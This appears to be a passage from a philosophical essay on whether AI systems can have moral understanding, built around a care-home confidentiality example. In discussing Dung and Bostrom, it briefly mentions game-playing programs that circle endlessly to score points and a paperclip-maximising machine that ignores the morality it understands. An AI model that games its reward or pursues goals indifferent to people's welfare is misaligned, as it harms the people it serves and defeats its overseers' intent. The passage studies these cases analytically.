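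Yet Anna seems to understand a good deal. She correctly counts the dishonesty against lying and the sleepless nights against telling the truth. Dishaw compares her with Xavier, a photographer on the same trip. Xavier could explain why it is usually wrong to make people anxious, but when he decides what to tell his own family, he gives their anxiety no weight. Anna has grasped something that Xavier hasn't, although he can give the explanation.

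Anna reaches the wrong verdict overall, but a defender of Hills might say that she still understands why lying to her parents is wrong *to some extent*, which it is. Dishaw answers with a case from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student (Dishaw calls him Pierre) had to choose between joining the French resistance and staying with his grieving mother. Suppose Pierre thinks that he would be a bad son if he left and that it would be dishonourable to stay. Both judgements are false because they are too harsh, so he can't understand why either is true. He still sees that his mother's need and his comrades' sacrifices matter. One could reply that Pierre must at least believe that his mother's need counts in favour of staying, and that this belief is true, but that reply comes very close to Dishaw's own view.

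On that view, what people understand is often how a consideration bears on what to do. Dishaw gives some conditions for this, though not a full definition. The consideration has to be true, and the agent has to be aware of it, take it to matter, and be disposed to use it well when she deliberates. Suppose you are lying in bed on a Sunday, wondering whether to go for a run, when you hear a removal van and remember that you promised to help a friend move house. You stop thinking about running and start thinking about what to wear for carrying furniture. You understand how the promise bears on your morning even if you couldn't say why promises bind anyone. Some reasons may have no further explanation. If marrying someone would make your life happy, that is a reason to do it, and there may be nothing more to say about why.

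This allows for finer judgements about the care home case. An assistant that asks the paramedic to wait while it rings the resident's son has made a serious mistake. But if it rang him because it thought that the danger was grave and that he could consent on her behalf, it understands more than an assistant that never considered the danger, although both have left the paramedic without an answer.

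Dishaw also describes someone with the opposite failing. A hedge fund manager plans to buy the rights to a medicine that many people need and raise its price steeply. He knows that this would be wrong and can give the reason, which is that he couldn't justify it to the patients who could no longer afford the drug. Dishaw adds that the manager may be able to correctly identify which slightly different deals would also be wrong, so the manager appears to have everything on Hills's list. But he asks himself "Who says I have to?" and concludes that he should do whatever makes the most money.

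Dishaw compares the ruthless manager with a weak-willed one, who concludes that he shouldn't raise the price but raises it anyway. The weak-willed manager lacks only the motivation to act on his correct conclusion, whereas the ruthless manager never reaches it. Dishaw uses this difference to argue against the idea that the ruthless manager understands morality perfectly and just doesn't care.

Another objection is that the ruthless manager can't really know what wrongness is, and so can't understand why anything is wrong. Dishaw thinks this standard is too demanding. Someone might believe that the word "bachelor" also applies to husbands who haven't spoken to their wives for a month. She would be mistaken about what bachelors are, but she could still understand why her bad-tempered brother, who plays video games all day, is one.

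The ruthless manager treats morality much as the scornful guest treats etiquette. He knows what the standard requires, can apply it to new cases and sees no reason to comply. If Dishaw has described him correctly, an agent can have all six abilities while grasping morality only as a set of correctness norms. But whether the manager is missing anything depends on what reasons there are. Dishaw assumes that the wrongness of an act gives everyone a strong reason against it. A Humean may think that a man who wants nothing but money has no such reason. On that view, the manager's "Who says I have to?" is a fair question and he hasn't misunderstood anything.

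### Knowing right from wrong

In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Paulina Sliwa argues against Hills that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong. Semler quotes her complaint that Hills "conflates having moral understanding and having the ability to articulate it". A nurse with thirty years' experience may know at once that she shouldn't repeat something a resident told her, but be unable to say more than "it wouldn't be right". Most families would still trust her to look after a parent more than they would trust a trainee who could write a good essay on privacy.

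Hills could stop requiring people to be able to articulate their moral understanding. As Dishaw notes, one can take moral understanding to be understanding why an act is right or wrong without requiring this. The night nurse can show that she grasps the reason by what she does when the details change. Hills and Sliwa would then agree in most cases about who has moral understanding.

Hills and Sliwa may still disagree about Eleanor. If moral understanding is a matter of moral knowledge, her friend seems to have given her some understanding. Sliwa can reply that a single piece of knowledge isn't the ability to know right from wrong, since Eleanor can't extend her judgement to eggs. But suppose the friend is always on the phone with her. Eleanor would then always know right from wrong, and anyone who denies that she understands must say that the ability has to be her own, which was Hills's point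 about the compass.

It is also unclear whether, on Sliwa's view, a machine that can't reason could have moral understanding just by reliably getting the answers right. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, doubts that Sliwa would accept this, because Sliwa treats reasoning as one of several routes to moral knowledge but may not think that an agent could do without it altogether. First-hand experience is another route, and Sliwa argues that Hills can't account for its importance. Belkoniene (2024), in *Moral understanding*, also holds that grasping a moral reason is a kind of knowledge, grounded in moral appreciation and connected with the virtues and the emotions.

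Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor set a much higher standard, requiring a moral agent to understand "the fabric of moral life" in a way that is holistic, integrated and richly embodied. Semler replies that most humans might fail this test, because people often go by intuition and find their own moral judgements confusing, and even philosophers struggle to make their ethical views coherent. Semler keeps only Wallach and Vallor's emphasis on connections, which Hills's abilities also capture.

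The reply works against the demand for a holistic, integrated grasp, which people probably do lack. It is weaker against the demand for embodiment, since people who are confused about ethics still have bodies. Semler's treatment of machines also suggests how Wallach and Vallor could answer. In the thesis, Semler considers the complaint that we hold machines to a higher standard than people, who are often biased and make up their reasons afterwards. Semler responds that people who fall short still show strong evidence of having the capacity. Wallach and Vallor could say the same about people whose moral views are incoherent. They would then need to explain how someone shows a capacity for an integrated grasp that she has never managed to exercise, using criteria that a machine couldn't meet just as easily.

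### An assistant that stores its answers

Suppose a developer gives a third assistant a huge file of questions about confidentiality, each with the correct answer and a good explanation. When asked a question, the assistant finds it in the file and reads out the answer and explanation. If examiners ask only questions in the file, the assistant will seem to have all six abilities. But it is in the same position as Eleanor, because a reliable adviser has told it each answer.

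Hills asks for performance in cases that are similar but not identical, but this doesn't exclude the third assistant, because the developer can store the similar cases too. The abilities therefore have to extend to cases whose answers nobody has supplied. This requirement concerns what the agent *would* do in such a case, even if none ever arises. A nurse who had met every possible case in forty years of work wouldn't lose her understanding as a result.

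In practice, the number of possible cases soon becomes too large for a file of answers. Suppose requests for information differ in only twenty yes-or-no respects, such as whether the resident has consented, whether the person asking is a nurse and whether anyone is in danger. There are then 2²⁰ possible requests, or about a million, and a phone could store the answers. With sixty respects there are 2⁶⁰, more than a million million million, and nobody could write all the answers. A new case will therefore usually expose an assistant that only looks answers up, provided the examiner can tell that the case is new. Semler points out that this is hard to tell when companies don't disclose a model's training data.

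The explanation is the best guide to how similar the new case should be. The same considerations should bear on the new case, even if they now favour a different answer. If the examiner only changes the neighbour's name, an assistant that ignores names will pass without understanding anything. But an assistant that fails when asked whether a newspaper should publish military secrets may still understand confidentiality in a care home. The examiner can use the explanation to change things that shouldn't matter, such as the illness or the language of the request, and see whether the answer stays the same, or to change one thing that should matter, such as whether the resident is conscious, and see whether the answer changes.

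This makes the test depend on the examiner's own moral views. An examiner who thinks consent matters only because disclosure upsets people will expect the assistant to tell the neighbour about a resident who could never find out, while one who thinks residents have a right to decide will expect it to refuse. There is also no natural point at which the cases become too distant. Someone who can deal with medical files but not with a journalist's sources understands confidentiality less broadly than someone who can deal with both. Since understanding comes in degrees, it may be enough to say how far an agent's understanding extends.

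Success in unseen cases can still come from a shortcut. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the numbers multiplied, so anyone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can tell that 47 × 38 ends in 6 without working out the product. Semler takes this example from research on language models. The trick gives the right last digit for numbers of any length, including numbers nobody has ever multiplied, but someone who knows only the trick can't multiply. An assistant that discloses a diagnosis whenever a request contains the word "emergency" might likewise do well for months, until a neighbour who is merely curious uses the word. Examiners therefore need cases where the likely shortcuts and the real reason lead to different answers, as with the two pinned bishops.

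Suppose, finally, that someone did complete the file, with an entry for every request the front desk could receive. The third assistant would never give a wrong answer. If an ability is only a tendency to give the right answers, the assistant has all six. But Hills requires the ability to draw a conclusion from a reason, and the assistant only finds the conclusion filed next to the reason. On this reading, the six abilities concern how an agent reaches its answers, and good answers to new questions are evidence of them only if the agent couldn't have looked the answers up. Whoever compiled the file may well have had to work the answers out. If so, she has the understanding her assistant lacks, just as Eleanor's friend may have understood why eating meat was wrong when Eleanor only knew that it was.

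## The view that understanding needs feeling, care or endorsement

Without looking anything up, an assistant might work out why the paramedic needs to know about the resident's diabetes, explain this to a colleague and handle new emergencies well. Some philosophers would still deny that it understands why her life matters. They might say that it feels nothing, that it doesn't care whether she lives, or that it has never made the home's values its own. These complaints are different, because a nurse at the end of a night shift may care a great deal about the residents while feeling only tired, and most people care about their friends without ever having asked whether they endorse doing so.

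### The pull of a reason

*Moral zombies* (Véliz 2021) draws on the idea of a zombie from the philosophy of mind, a being that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one but has no conscious experience. A moral zombie would donate to charity and betray its friends just as people do, but would never feel empathy, guilt or pain. Véliz argues that it couldn't be a moral agent, and that algorithms are relevantly similar to it because they lack sentience, by which she means the capacity to feel at least pleasure and pain.

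Véliz argues that an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it can feel their pull. Suppose a moral zombie is standing on your foot, and it steps off when you tell it that this hurts. If it has never felt pain, Véliz says, it is unclear that it is responding to the reason you gave. Similarly, if a robot offers to carry a stranger's heavy shopping, the stranger's aching arms are an instruction to it rather than a reason, because it has no wish to relieve her and no idea what aching arms feel like. When people think of badly hurting someone, they may flinch as they remember what pain is like, and this helps guide what they do. An agent that felt nothing could at most have "values" in the form of a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

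Véliz also claims that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and can only program it. This claim was more plausible in 2021. In a conversation with Muhammad about AI companions, Claude Sonnet wrote that evidence of serious harm would make a ban more defensible, which looks like responding to a reason. Véliz can reply that Muhammad's words merely triggered a different output, but then her case rests entirely on the absence of feeling, because the machine's behaviour no longer supports it.

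Semler answers that an agent could respond to a moral reason without feeling anything. It could notice someone's pain by knowing the signs, and it isn't obvious that weighing the pain or changing its decision would require a feeling. Someone dividing money between two people might reconsider on learning that one of them had stolen from the other, whatever she felt about it. People sometimes follow their reasoning when they don't feel moved by it, and sometimes their feelings mislead them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they wouldn't be frightened or frustrated. Semler thinks that if we learned that no feeling had influenced a long series of someone's sensitive moral decisions, we wouldn't conclude that she was unresponsive to moral reasons.

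This is convincing about particular decisions. A nurse who turns a bedridden resident every two hours to prevent sores needn't feel anything each time. But she knows what it is like to be sore, and Véliz requires no more than that. Véliz accepts that a person who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour, because some sense of pleasure and pain is enough.

Feeling might also matter because of praise and blame. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, find two main arguments for requiring consciousness. One is that competent moral decisions depend on things like compassion, and the other is that blame loses its meaning if its target can't feel remorse. Véliz adds that locking a robot in a cell would be mere theatre, and that blaming algorithms lets the people who built them escape responsibility. She may be right about both, but an assistant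 could understand why it was wrong to leave a resident's file open in the lounge even if punishing it would be pointless.

Functionalists, who define moral agency by what an agent does, reply that nobody can observe anyone else's feelings directly. We judge one another's moral agency by what we say and do, so functionalists propose that agency consists in those observable features. Behdadi and Munthe point out that the same facts also support the more modest proposal that we treat whatever shows the usual signs *as if* it had the relevant mental states. That may be good practical advice, but an assistant that deserves such treatment might still not understand.

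### Pain from the outside

Semler's main argument against requiring feeling relies on a third-person concept of pain, the one we use when somebody else is in pain. An agent could have this concept and lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like. It would still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations and fulfil them. Its grasp of the concept of pain would be incomplete, but nobody fully grasps any concept.

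People also seem to understand the moral importance of things they have never felt. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why being one should affect how others treat a person. Conversely, a woman who has only been sad may go badly wrong if she assumes that this tells her what depression is like. Nobody knows what it is like for an octopus to suffer, yet many people understand why it would be wrong to make one suffer. Semler argues that in each case we understand more than we could draw from our own experience.

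Semler admits that the people in these examples are all conscious and have each felt something bad, even if it wasn't the thing in question, so the examples don't show that an agent with no experience at all could understand suffering. The claim that a being could have moral understanding without consciousness is partly speculative, because no existing being does. Semler therefore tries to shift the burden of proof to anyone who insists that a little experience is necessary, asking them to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and why having felt some pain would help an agent understand the rest of morality.

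The case of Eleanor, who had only her friend's word that eating meat is wrong, suggests an answer to the first demand. An agent that has never felt anything has only other people's word that pain is bad. If we ask it why, it can say that people in pain want the pain to stop. On a Humean view, this may be the full explanation, and the agent has grasped it. But a realist like Parfit will say that people have reason to want the pain to stop because of what it is like. The agent can repeat this too, but it doesn't know what pain is like.

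Semler could reply that explanations have to end somewhere, and that people who have felt pain can't say why the feeling is bad either. That is true, but they don't need anyone to tell them that it is bad. So the reply seems weakest here, at least if the badness of pain doesn't reduce to anyone's desires.

The second demand is harder to meet. The resident's right to decide who knows about her illness doesn't obviously depend on how anything feels, since a neighbour could violate it without her finding out. An agent with no conscious experience might therefore understand why consent matters about as well as a nurse does, but understand less well why one shouldn't leave a resident in pain.

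### Colours and moral emotions

Raffaele Rodogno makes a different argument, which Semler discusses at length. Rodogno holds that using the concept *morally wrong* correctly requires mastering when certain emotions are called for. He compares it to the concept *red*, which he takes to consist partly in the experience of seeing red things. He imagines a blind woman with a device that gives her the frequency of the light from anything she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people can, but he thinks she can't grasp why some colours seem calm or cheerful, because that depends on how they look. Similarly, he thinks someone without moral emotions would miss part of what it is for an act to be wrong.

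Semler finds it implausible that the blind woman lacks the concept *red* altogether just because she can't draw a few conclusions. In Frank Jackson's thought experiment, Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether she learns anything when she first sees red, but they generally assume she already has the concept. The blind woman can also learn that blue makes people calm, and what happens in their brains when it does. She might guess that red suggests anger, since blood and fire are red.

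This works well against the claim that she lacks the concept, but the comparison may make an agent with no feelings seem to understand more than it does. The blind woman has felt calm and angry, so when she connects colors with feelings, she lacks experience only of the colors. An agent that had never felt anything would lack experience of both sides of such a connection. It might learn that betrayal makes people angry in the way she learns about blue, but it would also know anger only from descriptions.

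Semler adds that we shouldn't assume that an agent without emotions would misuse the word "wrong". A zombie would use it exactly as people do. But it does so only because philosophers define zombies that way, so the example isn't evidence about whether anyone could build one. Rodogno also thinks that people need emotions to acquire the concept as they grow up. Semler answers that another kind of learner might acquire it from examples or definitions. That seems possible, but we can't point with confidence to a case where it has happened.

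Rodogno's formula may require less than he wants. The care-home assistant could know that a resident's daughter would be right to be angry if the staff gossiped about her mother, and that she would be wrong to be angry with the nurse who told the paramedic. It would then have some mastery of when anger is called for without ever having been angry. The analogy with colour is meant to show that this isn't real mastery, but it does so only if someone who has to learn about colours from a device doesn't understand them, which Semler denies.

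### Judgement without a rulebook

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, discuss weapons that choose their own targets. They argue that no list of rules can capture human moral judgement. A person who judges well may need to adjust her principles and verdicts about cases until they fit together, imagine how an act would affect others, or just see that a fact matters morally. They think a robot can't do any of these things, so it can't replicate moral judgement.

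Véliz illustrates the trouble with rules. A programmer who wants a robot not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry. The robot will then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccination, but there will always be another case she didn't foresee. The care home's manager would face the same problem if he added an exception for paramedics to the confidentiality rule. He would soon need another rule for off-duty paramedics, and then perhaps one for an off-duty paramedic who has just found the resident on the floor.

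Semler replies that this is a problem with one way of programming machines and has nothing to do with consciousness. An agent that feels nothing need not work from a rulebook, and could deliberate much as people do. The reply looks stronger now that developers can train language models on examples and feedback without having to write out moral rules.

A trained model still follows rules of a kind, since a computer calculates its outputs by arithmetic. But these aren't moral rules, and nobody could derive "tell the paramedic" from them. The cells in a nurse's brain presumably obey laws of chemistry, and this doesn't reduce her moral judgement to a list of rules. If the argument from codifiability excluded every mechanism that follows rules of any kind, it would exclude her too.

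Semler's reply can't establish that training produces judgement. A model that learned from people's approval may have learned what people approve of rather than what is right. Approval is a better proxy for what is right than whether anyone cries, but the model would still go wrong wherever people tend to approve of the wrong thing. This is a reason to test the model in such cases, and it would apply equally to a conscious trainee who had learned only to please her supervisor.

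Purves and colleagues' second objection doesn't depend on rules. They argue that even if a robot's decisions matched the best human ones, it wouldn't make them for the right reasons. Semler answers that an agent acts for a moral reason if it believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and therefore helps. Neither the belief nor the desire needs to feel like anything. Someone who wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard may have no feeling of wanting it. Purves and colleagues could accept this about people and still doubt that anything in a robot counts as a desire. Semler is surely right that many ordinary desires come with no particular feeling, though not everyone will accept a purely functional account of desire.

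### Endorsing a rule

Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, asks for something that may not involve feeling at all, and takes no position on whether machines could be conscious. He imagines a maintenance robot, MU14, that is trying to get into the next room. When a crate blocks the doorway, the robot checks that it may move the crate and does so. Later the obstacle is Frank, a large, slightly drunk colleague who refuses to budge. MU14 has a built-in taser, and Podschwadek gives it three beliefs:

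- **A:** Tasering Frank would be an effective way to clear the doorway.
- **B:** Tasering Frank is morally impermissible in these circumstances.
- **C:** It is morally good to accept B as a justified verdict on A.

With C, the robot endorses the moral rule, meaning it takes the rule to be binding whether or not following it is useful. A robot that spared Frank only because it feared being dismantled would have done the right thing without endorsing the rule. Podschwadek still thinks an agent needs some motivation besides these beliefs, but he doesn't say what kind.

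His account fits the contrast between correctness norms and something more, because he takes B to be roughly the belief that a certain moral system forbids tasering Frank. A chess player has the same kind of belief when she thinks the rules forbid a move. On this reading, MU14 could have B without caring what the system forbids, and C is supposed to add what B lacks.

An agent that can endorse its rules can also reject them. Podschwadek expects that a clever machine would soon notice that its moral rules conflict and leave many cases undecided. It might then try to improve the rules or stop treating them as guides to action. A manufacturer could prevent this by making the rules impossible to reconsider, but then the machine would be good only in the sense that a sharp knife is good. Podschwadek requires only that people could question what they have learned, not that they think through three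 levels of belief before acting, which they rarely do.

Semler likewise holds that moral agents must be able to revise their decisions in light of reasons, and argues that this doesn't require consciousness. MU14's three beliefs seem to support this, since none of them involves a feeling. But Podschwadek wants the agent to be able to revise more than its decisions. For example, an assistant might weigh consent against danger very well but be unable to ask whether consent matters at all.

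It isn't clear that such an assistant would lack understanding, because Podschwadek's argument is about whether an agent deserves praise. Some nurses are so gentle that they couldn't seriously consider hitting a resident. Perhaps they deserve less credit than someone who is tempted, but we wouldn't infer that they don't see why it is wrong. Understanding does seem to require the ability to consider an objection. If a visitor argues that privacy is an outdated value, an assistant that understands why privacy matters should be able to follow the argument and say where it fails, but it doesn't need to be capable of giving up privacy as a value.

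C also has a problem. If "morally good" in C means "good according to the moral system", then C is just one more belief about the system's content. A system could contain the rule "accept these rules", and the mafia's code might too. If "morally good" means more than that, then grasping this further meaning makes the difference, and it would make the same difference in B. Adding a level of belief therefore doesn't turn the grasp of a correctness norm into the grasp of an authoritative one.

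### What psychopaths know

Psychopaths are the best-known human evidence on whether understanding morality requires moral emotions. They show little guilt or sympathy but are often intelligent, and Véliz cites the view that they can report what other people think is wrong without any conviction of their own. If this is right, they understand morality only as other people's standards.

Psychologists have tested this with the moral/conventional task, which Elliot Turiel and his colleagues developed for children. The experimenter describes a child who hits another child and one who talks in class, and asks whether each act was wrong and how bad it was. She then asks whether it would be all right if the teacher said anyone could do it. Even young children tend to answer that talking would then be fine but hitting would still be wrong. They seem to treat the rule about talking, but not the wrongness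 of hitting, as a convention that an authority can suspend. Semler thinks having moral concepts plausibly requires at least the ability to draw this distinction. Researchers have adapted the task for machines.

For *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995), James Blair gave the task to offenders in two English secure hospitals. Ten had high scores on a standard psychopathy checklist, and ten had low scores. In some of the stories, schoolchildren hurt others or broke things, and in the rest they only broke school rules. Only the low scorers distinguished the two kinds of act in the usual way. The high scorers tended to say that even talking in class would still be wrong with the teacher's permission, whereas Blair had expected them to say that hitting would be all right with permission. They were also less likely than the low scorers to mention the harm to the victim when explaining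 why an act was wrong.

Blair suggested that the psychopaths condemned everything because they wanted to show that they had reformed. He inferred that they couldn't tell which acts were merely against the rules, since otherwise they would have condemned only the right ones. However, a man who hopes to leave a secure hospital has a reason to sound strict whether or not he can tell the difference. The result also comes from only twenty people. Their explanations are perhaps better evidence than their verdicts, because a man who wanted to make a good impression could have mentioned the victim.

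Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove the incentive to sound strict in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012). They tested 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy and a group of people who weren't in prison. They told participants that other people had judged half of the listed acts to be wrong even without any rule against them, and asked which acts these were. Condemning every act no longer helped, because it would get half the answers wrong. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he performed, but intelligence and some individual components of the score did.

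This study is larger than Blair's and controls for the main problem with his, so it considerably weakens the claim that psychopaths can't tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. But it may also have made the task easier, because someone could sort the acts correctly by working out what most people think, without seeing for himself why permission makes no difference to hitting. An anthropologist could do the same with the taboos of a society she was visiting. So the result fits both the claim that psychopaths understand morality and the claim that they only know other people's standards.

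Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and their colleagues doubted that the task measured what it was supposed to. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007), they pointed out that nearly all the harmful acts in earlier studies were the kind that happen in a school playground. They put a wider range of cases to about 1,600 people online. In one, a ship's officer whips a sailor who was drunk on duty. Participants were much readier to accept the whipping if it took place three hundred years ago, when it was common and legal, than on a modern ship. They were also readier to accept rough treatment of soldiers in a military training programme if the authorities allowed it. So people sometimes think that whether it is wrong to harm someone depends on when and where it happens or whether it is permitted.

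The participants may have had good reasons for this. Some may have been excusing an officer who knew no better, rather than approving of the whipping, and official permission may have suggested that the rough training served a purpose. But the finding makes the task a poor test of moral understanding outside the playground. An agent that says permission never affects whether a harmful act is wrong has missed something, since a patient's permission distinguishes surgery from assault.

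Psychopaths are conscious, so even if they lacked moral understanding, this wouldn't show that an agent without consciousness must lack it. Véliz agrees that sentience isn't sufficient, but holds that moral emotions require it. She also cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. Semler offers two other explanations of psychopaths' behavior. They may understand morality and choose to ignore it, or their difficulties may come from poor control over their own reasoning and conduct rather than a lack of empathy.

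Elisa Aaltola distinguishes cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. Psychopaths are said to be good at the first and bad at the second, and autistic people the reverse. Since autistic people deliberate morally and psychopaths seem not to, Aaltola concludes that moral agency requires affective empathy. This argument relies on sweeping generalisations about two large groups, and psychopaths differ from other people in many ways besides empathy. Semler thinks cognitive empathy could supply everything an agent needs to reason about other people, but concedes that no being with only cognitive empathy exists to test this on.

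### Knowing what is right and not caring

Philosophers call a person an amoralist if she can tell right from wrong as well as anyone but is completely unmoved by the difference. She might write good papers on ethics or give her friends sound moral advice. Externalists about moral motivation think such a person is possible. Strong internalists deny it, because they hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is necessarily at least somewhat motivated to do it. Many internalists make the weaker claim that this holds only for people who are, for instance, psychologically normal or practically rational. They can accept that a severely depressed nurse might judge that she ought to get up and help a resident but have no motivation to do so.

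Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which about 41% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards internalism and about 45% towards externalism. So anyone who thinks moral understanding requires care relies on a view about which specialists are divided.

Dung argues that moral understanding doesn't entail moral motivation. He is defending Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom's example is a vastly superhuman machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Critics object that a machine better than people at all other reasoning should also be better at moral reasoning, and so should realise that this goal isn't worth pursuing. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond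 to ethical considerations may depend on each other.

Dung grants that the machine might be the best moral philosopher there has ever been. But if it wants only paperclips, he says, it has no motive to act on its moral conclusions or to change its goal, since a new goal would probably mean fewer paperclips. People do sometimes change their deepest goals on reflection, but Dung suggests that their truly final goals may be drives such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This isn't very persuasive, because hunger strikers seem to put a cause above food. His other suggestion, that developers can train the same kind of system to pursue almost any reward, is more promising. Game-playing programs, for example, have learned to go round in circles forever because doing so scored points. Dung leaves open whether goals would be this independent of abilities in a system that could do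 most of what people do.

Olle Häggström tried to use internalism against the orthogonality thesis. If there are moral truths and people can know them, a superintelligence would know them too, and if strong internalism is true, it would then be motivated to act on them. Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement and can't be used to predict how a machine will behave. Strong internalists accept that a professor of ethics could be unmoved by anything she teaches. They say that she isn't making genuine moral judgements, either because she doesn't fully grasp the concept of wrongness or because by "wrong" she means only what other people call wrong. They would say the same of a machine that said killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips.

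This reply succeeds as a defence of the orthogonality thesis, but the claim about understanding is still open to objection. If strong internalism is true, the paperclip machine makes no genuine moral judgements. It may know everything about what people call wrong, and so understand morality as a body of correctness norms, but it can't understand why it ought not to kill without judging that it ought not to. So Dung's claim that moral understanding doesn't entail moral motivation holds only if strong internalism is false, or if "understanding" means just this theoretical knowledge.

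Véliz takes a Humean view of motivation, on which beliefs alone don't move anyone to act, and concludes that an agent without feelings would have no moral motivation. Semler agrees that an agent needs something to motivate it, but doesn't think it has to be a feeling. An agent that felt nothing could still want other people's lives to go well. It might even have fewer selfish desires than most of us, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying them. Many Humeans think that wanting something means being disposed to bring it about. If they are right, care doesn't require consciousness, and even a strong internalist could allow that an agent without feelings makes genuine moral judgements.

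Strong internalism is hard to accept about people who once cared. A burned-out nurse may still be able to explain to a trainee why one knocks before entering a resident's room, and answer all his questions well, while no longer feeling any inclination to knock. It seems more natural to say that she has stopped caring than that she no longer thinks she ought to knock. A strong internalist can answer that she is relying on what she learned when she did care, much as a composer who has gone deaf still knows how a violin sounds. But an assistant that had never cared about anyone would have no such learning to rely on.

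## What tests of artificial agents show

Some artificial agents can give no reason for what they do. In reinforcement learning, a developer specifies a reward, and a program tries out actions until it learns which ones earn the most reward in each situation. Suppose a developer trained the care-home assistant this way, rewarding it for turning away nosy neighbours and for helping paramedics. Even if it handled both perfectly, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) point out in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that the only justification it could offer is that it maximised the reward. If someone serves us a vegan lunch and says she thought it was the right thing to do, we may well accept that, but Knoks and Slavkovik think we would be less ready to take a machine's word for it.

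Knoks and Slavkovik also borrow the idea of "getting things right" from recent work in philosophy. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying gets things right, but someone who gives the same amount because most doctors have brown eyes doesn't. The reward-trained assistant conforms to the confidentiality rule, but we can't tell from its good record which facts about the paramedic it responds to, and it may have learned to look for a uniform.

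### A system that writes its reasons down

One solution is to make the reasons part of the program. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wraps around an existing AI agent. A moral module works out which types of action are permissible, the agent picks the most useful action of a permissible type, and a guard blocks anything else. The moral module uses a logic that the philosopher John Horty developed. Its basic unit is the default, a rule that a certain kind of fact favours a certain kind of act unless something defeats it. Some defaults rank above others.

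The care home needs only two defaults to begin with:

- **δ₁:** If information is confidential, withhold it.
- **δ₂:** If there is an emergency in which the information would help, tell the paramedic.

The ranking is δ₁ < δ₂, which means that δ₂ wins if they conflict.

| Who asks | Defaults triggered | Default defeated | What is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour | δ₁ | None | Withholding |
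| The paramedic, with the resident unconscious | δ₁ and δ₂ | δ₁ | Telling |
| An off-duty paramedic who is merely curious | δ₁ | None | Withholding |

When the paramedic asks, the diagnosis is still confidential and there is an emergency, so the facts trigger both defaults. The assistant can't both tell him and not tell him, so the higher-ranked δ₂ defeats δ₁. The assistant can then explain its answer quite well. It can say that confidentiality favoured silence, the emergency favoured speaking, and the emergency took priority. It can also say that it would have stayed silent if there had been no emergency.

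In this explanation, the resident's missing consent is outweighed, because δ₁ still applies but is outranked. If her missing consent doesn't count at all while she is unconscious, the system would need a way to switch δ₁ off, and a ranking can't do that.

It is less clear that the assistant understands why δ₂ ranks above δ₁. In Jahn and colleagues' own example, a hypothetical AI therapist starts with a default to protect private data. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The therapist does nothing because his location is private. A human adviser objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module then adds a default for reporting such risks and ranks it above every default that the patient's message triggered.

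The therapist has only the adviser's word that the risk of harm outranks privacy, much as Eleanor had only her friend's word that eating meat is wrong. It knows a little more than she did, because it can cite the harm as the reason for reporting.

A developer could add a further default to support the ranking, perhaps that privacy is worth little to a dead patient. It isn't a serious objection that the system would eventually run out of such explanations, because people do too. A better objection is that the ranking doesn't respond to details. At the care home, δ₂ outranks δ₁ whether the resident is almost certain to die or has a tiny chance of dying, and whether the secret is a common illness or an affair that would break up three families. A nurse who understood why the danger mattered would also see when it mattered less. The developer can write narrower defaults for all these cases, but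 would then be doing the moral thinking for the system.

The same is true of the facts that trigger the defaults. Something has to recognise that the situation is an emergency, that the insulin is relevant to it and that the resident's quarrel with her son isn't, and recognising this is most of the work.

The therapist's next patient adds "please do not intervene". The system has a default to follow patients' wishes, but nobody has ranked it against the default to report harm. The moral module therefore counts both acts as permissible and leaves the choice to the agent it is supposed to guide, which may choose whichever act best serves its other goals. This result accurately reflects that the stored reasons don't settle the case, but a person who understood both reasons would usually have more basis for choosing.

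Jahn and colleagues say that their framework can also handle law, cultural conventions and company policies. A default that requires hats in the treehouse would work the same way as δ₂, and an adviser could rank it higher. So the logic can't distinguish weak reasons from authoritative ones. GRACE does follow norms, at least on the looser reading of "because", since it represents them explicitly and would behave differently without them. Jahn and colleagues don't claim more than this. They treat the system only *as if* it were a moral agent. They have built two partial prototypes so far, and a full evaluation is still to come.

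Language models learn the logic of "must" and "may" from text, not from rules written by a developer. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how models reason with such words when the words express norms and when they express what is likely or certain. The two uses support different conclusions. If the cleaner must be in the lounge by now, we normally conclude that she is there, but if she must knock before entering, we can't conclude that she knocked. The same inferences hold for the rules of a treehouse club, so even a perfect score would be evidence only about whether a model can apply norms, which it needs to do to follow them.

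### Performance and competence

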